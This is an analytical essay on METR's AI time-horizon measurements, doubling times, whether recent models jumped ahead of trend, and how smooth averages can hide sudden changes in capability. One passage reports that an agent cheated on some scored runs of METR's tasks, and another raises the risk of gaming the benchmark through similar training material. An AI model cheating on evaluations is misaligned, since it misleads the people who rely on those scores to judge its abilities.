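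The evidence for steady acceleration is weaker than the evidence for a bend. In February 2026, akimakimov argued that the doubling time had already fallen to about 77 days and was still shrinking, and projected a horizon of more than 60 hours by July. That argument relied on the uncorrected figures, especially the newest one. GPT-5 came eight months after o1 and had a horizon about 4.5 times as long, which implies a doubling time of about 113 days. The doubling time was about 126 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and 91 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The case that growth was speeding up at the end of 2025 therefore depends on Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and its estimate has a very wide interval. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months also fits poorly with one that was already below 80 days and falling, although a trend fitted over a long period could understate a recent acceleration.

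People have interpreted other measures of AI capability besides time horizons in the same conflicting ways. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

### How far ahead the largest steps were

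Claude Opus 4.6 is the model that has prompted most talk of a jump. Anthropic released it 56 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and its corrected horizon is about twice as long. At one doubling every 89 days, 56 days should have brought about 0.6 of a doubling. AI Impacts' formula for the size of a discontinuity, with days in place of years, gives:

1 doubling × 89 days − 56 days = 33 days

The model was about a month ahead of the trend. Had it come out in March instead of February, it would have been exactly on the line. Other reasonable choices of data or trend give very different answers:

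| What changes in the calculation | Distance from the trend |
|---|---|
| Nothing: corrected horizons, 89-day doubling | 33 days ahead |
| Horizons from before the correction (6.6 and 14.5 hours) | 46 days ahead |
| 131-day doubling | 75 days ahead |
| 196-day doubling | 140 days ahead |
| Claude Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its interval (5 hours) | 79 days behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of its interval (66 hours) | 252 days ahead |
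| Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks only (7.2 hours) | 33 days behind |

Much of the surprise at the result came from comparing it with the older, slower trend. For someone who still expected a doubling every 196 days, the model arrived almost five months early. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes her surprise in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the start of 2026, with the record at about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Steady growth along her median path would have brought the record to 12 hours in late July, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level in early February. Her forecast allowed for somewhat faster growth than the long-run average, but not for a doubling every 89 days.

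Akimakimov concluded from the uncorrected figures that Anthropic had made a specific breakthrough in architecture or training. The 46-day excess was weak support for this, and the correction removed nearly two weeks of it. The last row of the table weakens the case further. About 15% of METR's suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. If GPT-5.2's horizon stays at about six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would be a month late instead of a month early.

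A few research problems account for nearly all of this difference. On one, which involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, the success rate rose from 0% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% with Claude Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from between 25 and 50% to between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate because the model is generally unusually good at this kind of optimisation work. So the improvement on those problems was probably real and sudden. It produced an apparent jump in the overall horizon because the suite has so few tasks of that length.

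The intervals in the first table make comparisons between models look somewhat less certain than they are. They include uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to choose, but the models attempted mostly the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised the estimates for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. This shared error cancels less fully near the upper end of the suite, where only the stronger model has few tasks that it fails.

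By the same formula, an earlier model, GPT-4, made a much larger step. Its horizon of about four minutes was three doublings above GPT-3.5's 30 seconds, and three doublings take 588 days at the long-run rate. OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 model a year before GPT-4, so the step exceeded the trend by about seven months. If we count from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, it exceeded the trend by 16 months.

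But GPT-3.5 was well below the trend, and GPT-4 was still a little below it. A trend line that starts at GPT-2 and doubles every 196 days passes through about 1.8 minutes in March 2022 and 6.5 minutes in March 2023. GPT-4 narrowed the gap, and progress then almost stopped for a year. This part of the series looks more like a staircase than a line, although it follows the long-run trend. METR has only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to cover the four years before GPT-4, which is too few to show whether the earlier growth was any more even.

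### What the tests could have missed

In the middle of the suite, METR's intervals extend about a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. A jump of one extra doubling, about three months of progress at the recent rate, could therefore be noise. A jump of four extra doublings between 2023 and 2025 would have given a model a time horizon 16 times as long as the trend predicted, and that would have stood out whichever curve METR had fitted.

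The critic Shashwat Goel doubts that the middle of the suite is as solid as this suggests. The Decoder, which pointed its readers to his critique, reported that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", but the full suite had 170 tasks at the time. Goel's 14 are the tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best horizons for most of 2025. If the curve depended on those tasks alone and had a slope of 0.6, an agent that went from solving seven of them to solving eight would gain about half a doubling. The real effect is smaller because the curve also uses the rest of the suite. Goel also worries that, because METR had made the topics of the tasks public, a developer could lengthen its models' horizons by training on similar material, even unintentionally. A jump produced this way would be weak evidence about software work in general.

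The end of the suite is a more serious problem. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and only 31 of them take eight hours or more. Suppose, to simplify, that all 31 take people 12 hours and that every agent has a slope of 0.6. The logistic curve then predicts these results:

| True horizon | Expected number of long tasks solved, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 16 |
| 24 hours | 20 |
| 48 hours | 24 |
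| 96 hours | 27 |
| 192 hours | 28 |

Chance alone would commonly move these counts by two or three tasks in either direction, so a model with a 192-hour horizon would be hard to distinguish from one with a 96-hour horizon, and not easy to distinguish from one with a 48-hour horizon. Yet going from 48 to 192 hours takes two doublings, or about six months of progress at the recent rate.

Running the agents more often on the same tasks would not narrow the interval much; that would require new tasks. Fithian calculates that if repeated runs on the same task were independent, an agent would have either all successes or all failures on about 60% of tasks. The actual share is 83%, so after the first run or two, another attempt at the same task adds little information.

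The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too, because METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The March note finds that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated. The note roughly estimates the inflation at 30%, though anything from zero to 60% is plausible. A simpler test, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers the recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

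The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Most of these adjustments affect the newest models more than older ones, so the recent trend is more likely to be too steep than too shallow.

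Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what TH1.1 can measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model's result as roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of the range. METR added the model to its chart on May 8, 2026, together with its warning about values above 16 hours, so the result is best read as a lower limit. A horizon of 16 hours would be 0.4 doublings above Claude Opus 4.6, which would not be surprising. A true horizon of 100 hours would be three doublings above Opus 4.6, but METR could not have confidently distinguished it from 16 hours.

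Horizon estimates can also depend on how cheating is scored. In June, METR published three values for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the agent had cheated, and did not regard them as robust. The horizon is shorter if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. Near the end of the suite, a few runs on long tasks can change the estimate a lot, so the scoring rule can determine whether a new model appears above or below the trend.

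Some people have tried to fill the gap without new tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models available can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived the figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, not from performance on tasks of that length. Such an estimate assumes that the past relation between the index and the horizon still holds, so it would miss any jump in the horizon that did not also appear in the index.

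### Longer tasks in TH2

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

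Longer tasks extend the range because strong models still fail some of them. On a 12-hour task, an agent with a 48-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a 77% chance of success, and one with a 192-hour horizon has a 92% chance. On a 96-hour task, the chances are 35% and 65%. With 31 tasks of that length, the weaker agent would solve about 11 and the stronger one about 20, a difference well beyond what chance would usually produce. These tasks would therefore reveal a jump of two doublings, which TH1.1 would probably have missed.

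Comparing a TH2 value with a TH1.1 value does not show whether a jump occurred between them. The previous change of suite altered the gap between two unchanged models by more than one doubling, and the TH2 tasks differ from the older ones in kind as well as length. A sound comparison requires testing several models on both suites and reasonable estimates of length for tasks that few people will ever complete while being timed.

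Even perfect estimates of task length would not show how difficulty for AI changes with length. Fithian points out that beyond 30 hours, difficulty may not keep rising with human time as it has below. There may be another flat range, where a task that takes a person a month is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes a week. If so, a small improvement in ability would move the measured horizon from a week to a month. Where difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models kept improving at their usual rate.

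## How a smooth average can hide sudden changes

A time horizon summarizes an agent's results on a whole suite of tasks, so it can rise steadily even if results on individual tasks change suddenly. Conversely, an agent that improves a little every month can appear to improve suddenly on some tests. The smooth trend on software tasks therefore does not by itself show that the underlying abilities grow smoothly.

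### Two hundred sudden changes

Suppose a suite has 200 tasks that range from one minute to about 17 hours, with 20 tasks in each of the ten doublings between those lengths. Each task has a date before which every new model always fails it and after which every new model always solves it. The tasks become solvable in order from shortest to longest, about nine days apart. Although each change is completely sudden, the horizon, defined here as the length of the longest task solved, doubles every six months for five years and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

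Real tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose, then, that each flip can come up to 18 months earlier or later than the task's length alone would suggest. On any given date, the models solve all of the shortest tasks, none of the longest, and a shrinking share of those in between. The result looks much like METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6:

| Doublings below the horizon | Share of tasks solved in the example | Logistic curve |
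|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 86% |
| 2 | 83% | 77% |
| 1 | 67% | 65% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 33% | 35% |
| −2 | 17% | 23% |
| −3 | 0% | 14% |

In the example, models solve each task either every time or never, so no task ever has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is the length at which they solve half of the tasks. If tasks flip early or late at random, the number solved on a given date will typically differ from its expected value by four or five, which moves the horizon by less than a quarter of a doubling. With only 20 tasks in the suite, the same randomness would move it by about 0.7 of a doubling. The trend is therefore smooth partly because the suite has many tasks.

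A smooth record is evidence against sudden changes that affect many tasks at once. If 40 of the 200 tasks depended on one missing skill, models would start solving them all when they acquired it, and the horizon would jump by roughly two doublings. But a smooth record is hardly any evidence against changes that affect a few tasks each and come on scattered dates. METR's horizons largely reflect how many tasks a model solves. Shashwat Goel's post *How to game the METR plot* reports that accuracy on the largest part of METR's original suite is enough to predict the straight-line trend.

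The real data lie between this example and one in which the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails every task. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its horizon. In the example, tasks of any one length flip on dates spread over three years. If each task instead took about a year to go from hardly ever solved to almost always solved, a third of them would have mixed results at any moment. With a doubling time of four months instead of six, the dates would span two years and each task's transition would take about eight months. These transition times are averages, so some tasks could flip overnight while others stay uncertain for years.

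### Steady improvement that looks like a leap

Now suppose that a task consists of many steps, that an agent completes each step with the same probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and that a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 50% horizon, *H*, is the number of steps at which that chance is one half:

p^H = 0.5, so H = ln 0.5 / ln p

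An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693. When *p* is close to one, the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The table shows an agent whose error rate halves in every period:

| Errors per step | Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
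| 10% | 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 5% | 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 27 steps | 8% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 55 steps | 28% |
| 0.63% | 99.37% | 111 steps | 53% |
| 0.31% | 99.69% | 221 steps | 73% |

The same agent's progress looks different in each column. Accuracy per step seems to be levelling off, while the horizon doubles steadily. On the 100-step task, the agent barely improves for two periods and then goes from almost certain failure to probable success.

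Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress appear to slow down when it hasn't. For the horizon to double every period, accuracy per step must follow p = 2^(−1/2^t), where *t* is the number of periods. Accuracy then rises by less each period, even though the horizon is growing exponentially.

### Ord's half-life

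Because the steps in METR's tasks are not marked, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead of counting steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Halving the hazard rate would double the horizon at every level of reliability, which would explain why Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon as for the 50% one.

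The model predicts the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons without further data. The 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. METR measured ratios of four to six. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise.

But a ratio consistently above 3.1 means that success falls more gradually than a single half-life allows. Agents fail more of the short tasks than the half-life model predicts, and solve more of the long ones. Part of the excess over 3.1 came from METR's fitting procedure. METR says that its penalty on steep slopes, which it removed in March 2026, had generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models.

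Differences between tasks could account for the rest. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for their length and the agent has a half-life of four hours on them, while the other half are hard and its half-life is 15 minutes. Across all the tasks, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at ten minutes and 50% at about 45 minutes. The ratio of the two lengths is about 4.5, within METR's range, even though the hazard rate is constant on every task. The hard tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the average up at longer lengths. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

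He later changed his mind about the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *s* sets the time scale, and *k* is the shape. A *k* of one gives Ord's original model. If *k* is below one, the risk of failure declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below one for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The estimates had changed little over the years, so the growth in horizons came from *s*. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well but differ sharply at the ends. Hamilton's Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long.

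The choice of curve may not matter much for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both exponential decay and METR's method to a set of mathematical programming problems, and the two produced very similar rankings. But the choice matters a great deal for explaining why agents fail.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Ord's revised conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazard rates. When Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but all had constant hazard rates, the Weibull fit gave a *k* of 0.53, which would have looked like a declining hazard rate.

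Running an agent twice on the same task can distinguish a constant hazard rate from the sudden changes in the example of the 200 flips. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally demanding two-hour task, so requiring two successes should halve the horizon, however much the tasks vary. In the example of the 200 flips, a model that solves a task once will solve it again, so requiring two successes does not change the horizon.

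Zhao's estimates for METR's data fall between these extremes. For the median frontier model (one with a horizon of at least 100 minutes), requiring two successes shortened the horizon by a factor of about 1.4 on TH1.1 and 1.3 on TH1. METR's tasks therefore look closer to all-or-nothing than a constant hazard rate would predict. This suggests that the risk of failing a task rises more than in proportion to its length, either because mistakes compound or because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for humans.

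The estimates have weak points. They assume that hard tasks are equally common at every length and that nobody chose reruns based on the results. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks whose lengths came from timed human attempts, none of the ten frontier models differed clearly from a constant rate. The work is a new preprint by a single author, who had AI assistants do much of the derivation, although the central identity takes only a line or two to check.

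### Making the same task longer

An experimenter can avoid many of these difficulties by lengthening one task and changing nothing else. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model didn't need outside knowledge or have to devise a plan, so any failure had to be a mistake in carrying out the steps.

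Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between four and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, whereas a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have kept it above 50% until turn 69.

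To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. As they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy fell further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled 100 correct turns almost perfectly but still did worse after seeing mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

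The researchers measured how many additions each of the leading models of 2025 could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's fivefold lead over Claude Sonnet 4 would come from a small difference in accuracy per step, roughly 99.99% versus 99.95%. GPT-5 did not stand out from the trend on METR's software tasks. Adding numbers is a narrow skill, and a model can also shorten the work by adding them in groups.

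In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. In all four domains, as tasks got longer, success rates held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early for website tasks and much later for operating system and database tasks.

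When GPT-5 models controlled the robot arms, success fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer. If failures were independent, success would drop to 7% only over a chain of about 34 jobs as hard as the shortest task, far more than these tasks contained. Longer tasks brought new kinds of failure, especially faulty plans and forgotten instructions. A language model classified the failures, and it agreed well with a human annotator in a check on 40 runs.

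The drop in success on longer tasks is probably less steep than it looks. For websites and operating systems, the researchers started only from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a trial run, and some of those successes must have been lucky. The robot agents had to write a whole plan in advance and could not correct it along the way. Even so, where success drops steeply with length, a modest increase in an agent's horizon is enough to take it from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to solving most of them.

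*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure rises as agents take more steps, with a collapse after as few as 16 self-chosen steps. Its projections are less trustworthy because they combine an average reliability of 61% per step with a 42% chance of completing eight steps, whereas 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The figures could be consistent if they average over agents of very different reliability, since the best agents would account for nearly all of the successes.

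### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated such effects when comparing small and large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper listed dozens of examples. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and larger versions did far better. If abilities could appear this abruptly, a developer might build a dangerous model even though the previous one had shown no sign of danger.

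Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rules had produced most of these leaps. An answer to an addition problem counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance improved gradually with size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that had supplied many of the examples, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. With a harsh enough rule, they could make even image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

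Some sudden changes survived this criticism. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On several tests, including one of school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. This remained true under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

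*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers an explanation of how sudden changes can coexist with a smooth average. It describes a network as learning separate skills, starting with those its training data require most often. In an artificial problem with many subtasks, the networks learned each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the loss fell suddenly on some pieces of text and gradually on others as the models got larger. This is close to the example of the 200 flips, with model size in place of time.

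The dispute was partly about which scale to use, and the right one depends on the purpose. Partial credit is better for predicting what the next model will do, because it reveals progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. But an accountant has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five, and an employer whose job needs many skills at once has no use for a model with only some of them. For them the sudden change is real, even if the underlying improvement was gradual and predictable.

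### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than on almost any other test. It consists of interactive puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. It later reported scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the scaffold it uses to compare models from different developers.

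In percentage points, progress seems to speed up sharply, from about seven points a month before July to about 24 points a month after it. But a percentage scale is compressed near zero. A model that improves its odds from one in 1,000 to one in 200 has made them five times better and gained less than half a point. Log-odds, which METR also uses for its curves, count equal multiples of the odds as equal steps:

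| Best score | Percentage | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July 24 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September 3 | 62.7% | 0.5 |

On a log-odds scale, the score rises by about one unit a month in both periods, so the apparent acceleration comes from expressing it as a percentage. Log-odds are also a choice of scale, and they suit a count of solved tasks better than this score, which also rewards efficient play.

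The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is still fast when measured in log-odds. On METR's tasks, where the log-odds rise by about 0.6 each time the horizon doubles, a gain of 5.8 would take nearly ten doublings, or almost three years at 110 days each. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose that much in less than six months. Ability at these puzzles may have grown much faster than ability in software, or the puzzles may be so similar in difficulty that a small improvement lets a model solve most of them at once. If ability at the puzzles grew only at the software rate, the log-odds would have to rise by nearly 4 per doubling to explain the whole gain, and a model would go from solving 2% of the puzzles to solving 98% in two doublings.

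It is hard to tell whether the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores included a jump, because a jump is a departure from an earlier trend and the test had no earlier trend. Every model scored close to zero when the test came out, and a score of 0.5% doesn't show whether a model is close to solving many puzzles or far from it. Publishing the test also gave developers a new target, so some of the gain may reflect effort that nobody had made before.

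Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. On the same September day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference came from the harness. Anyone who compared the March score with the 99.9% would count a change of harness as progress in the model.

### Success on each task over time

Fitting better curves to the averaged results is unlikely to reveal changes that the average hides. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task. He tried four shapes of growth, which all fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. The straight-line trend gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 for when the horizon reaches 125 years, and a curve that bends upward gave July 2028 to March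 2032.

A record of how often successive models solve each task would be much more informative than an average. Suppose researchers make a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, in order of release, and enter the number of successes in each cell. A row that goes from no successes to all successes between one model and the next, and stays there, suggests a sudden change, while a row that climbs through one, three and five successes out of six suggests a gradual one. If many tasks that require the same skill show a sudden change at the same model, that skill has improved suddenly, even if the average over all tasks hardly moves.

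METR has published much of the data needed to look for sudden changes. The TH1.1 release that Zhao analysed contains 24,008 runs on 228 tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI systems, or about four runs for each combination of system and task. That is enough to estimate a horizon but too few to tell when systems switch from failing a task to succeeding at it. An agent that fails six times out of six could still have a true success rate as high as 39%, and one that succeeds six times out of six could have a rate as low as 61%. What seems to be a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding might therefore be only a modest improvement. Thirty runs per combination would narrow those limits to about 10% and 90%. Extra runs on the same tasks would make sudden changes easier to detect, though they would do little to make the horizon estimate more precise.

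Better records would still have gaps because leading models come out weeks or months apart. An ability that grew steadily between two releases therefore looks the same from outside as one that appeared suddenly. Developers could fill the gaps by running the same tasks on copies of a model saved at intervals during training. To find out what happens within a task, Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer portions of the same task and planting errors along the way. This would help separate agents that fail because of their own earlier mistakes from agents that recover from mistakes but fail at a harder problem later.

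## Levels and growth rates in mathematics, web use, cyber security and driving

In mid-2025, the best AI models could handle science questions, contest mathematics and programming tasks that take people roughly one to three hours, but only web and computer tasks that take a minute or two. Time horizons were doubling every two to six months in most of these domains, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's driving system. These estimates come from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which applied the method used for software tasks to benchmarks made by others. Since then, several groups have built up a detailed record for cyber security, while mathematics has become harder to measure.

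### Estimating horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new tests for the study. It used nine existing benchmarks (the appendix describes eleven, including METR's own suite) that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. Where scores were available for separate tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted the horizon and the slope, β, together. It fitted each trend to the frontier models only.

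For many benchmarks, the only public result is one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and β. In those cases METR assumed a β of about 0.6, the average on its own software suite, and then searched for the horizon at which the curve predicts the model's actual score.

OSWorld shows how much can depend on that assumption. It is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, which the agent carries out by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2025 that people solved about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, and that the best system solved 42.5%. METR divides the human times by the human success rate, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times of the successful ones suggest. That lengthens the median task to about 155 seconds. If every task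 were that long, a score of 42.5% or 85% would imply these horizons:

| Score on the benchmark | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.5% | 77 seconds | 109 seconds | 130 seconds |
| 85% | 2 hours 22 minutes | 19 minutes | 7 minutes |

The choice of slope hardly affects the estimated horizon when an agent solves close to half the tasks, but at 85% the longest estimate is 20 times the shortest. The slope also affects the growth rate, since a rise in success rate from 42.5% to 85% is 3.4 doublings with a slope of 0.6 but 1.7 with a slope of 1.2. If the true slope for computer use is twice what METR assumed, the computer-use horizon has been growing half as fast as METR estimated.

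METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Its public scores are split into easy, medium and hard problems, so the researchers could compare the true slope with the assumed 0.6. The true slope was much steeper, so the assumed one made the models' horizons appear to grow too quickly. Kwa, who had practised such problems for job interviews, estimated that an easy one takes eight minutes and a hard one 40. The hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones, instead of five times, for the slope to match that of the software suite. By that comparison, the slope on LiveCodeBench is about 1.4. The shortcut worked better on METR's own suite, giving horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%.

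The human times are often rough too. For MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics examination with 15 questions in 180 minutes, he estimated how a good contestant would divide the time by assuming that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. This gives about five minutes for the shortest question and 24 for the longest.

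These times alone couldn't support a horizon of an hour or more, so the long AIME horizons depend heavily on the correction for human failure. Kwa estimated that a contestant who gets about ten questions right, which puts them among the top 250 or so in the United States, has a 98% chance of solving the first question and a 10% chance of solving the last. For the last question, dividing 24 minutes by 0.10 gives four hours, which is longer than the three-hour exam. This is roughly the total time that contestants of that standard would spend if they tried the question one after another until someone solved it. Using the very best contestants instead would shorten both the task lengths and the models' horizons. METR did not apply this correction to its software tasks, so its software horizons may be too short by comparison.

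### Results by domain

The table gives METR's results for the best models in the first half of 2025. METR states that horizons for web and computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. We calculated the web and computer use figures by applying that ratio to a typical software and reasoning horizon of 100 minutes.

| Domain and benchmark | Source of human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Quality of the data |
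|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's own suite) | Timed contractors for most tasks | about 100 min | about 4 months | Best of the group; eight runs per task |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Two experts' times for each question | 50–200 min | 2–6 months | Results for each question, but few questions and a narrow range of lengths |
| Contest mathematics (mock AIME) | Estimated from the exam's time limit | 50–200 min | about 3 months | Results for each question; no timed contestants |
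| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Kwa's own times on 28 questions | 50–200 min | 2–6 months | One person's times |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | Rule of thumb for each difficulty level | 50–200 min | 2–6 months | Scores by difficulty; some strong early models missing |
| Web use (WebArena) | Recorded human attempts | roughly 1–2.5 min | similar to software | No results for separate tasks |
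| Computer use (OSWorld) | Length of human demonstrations | roughly 1–2.5 min | similar to software | Overall scores only; β assumed |
| Driving (Tesla) | Distance divided by an assumed speed | – | about 20 months | Reports from drivers and tracking apps |

The ranges are approximate. METR puts the lower end of the main group at 50 minutes in one place and 30 in another. Errors in the human times alone could explain some of the spread. A systematic error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, could account for much of the difference between horizons of 50 and 200 minutes, but only a small part of a fiftyfold gap.

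The gap between computer use and the main group can also be expressed in time. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind:

| Size of the gap | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 times | 5.3 | 21 months | 37 months |
| 50 times | 5.6 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

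Widening the gap from 40 to 100 times adds about half a year with the shorter doubling time and more than a year with the longer one.

It is less clear why the gap was so large. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them, often after the agent had described a sensible plan. Difficulty reading the screen and clicking accurately could therefore explain much of the lag. But METR found about equally short horizons on WebArena, which gives agents the structure of each web page as text.

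METR also fitted robotics data from 18 tasks in RLBench, a set of exercises for a simulated robot arm. It used the length of the demonstrations that come with the tasks as the human times. These robot-arm demonstrations are a poor guide to how long a person would need, and the benchmark has no public results for individual tasks. METR's list of further work began with getting more detailed results for RLBench, OSWorld, WebArena and MATH.

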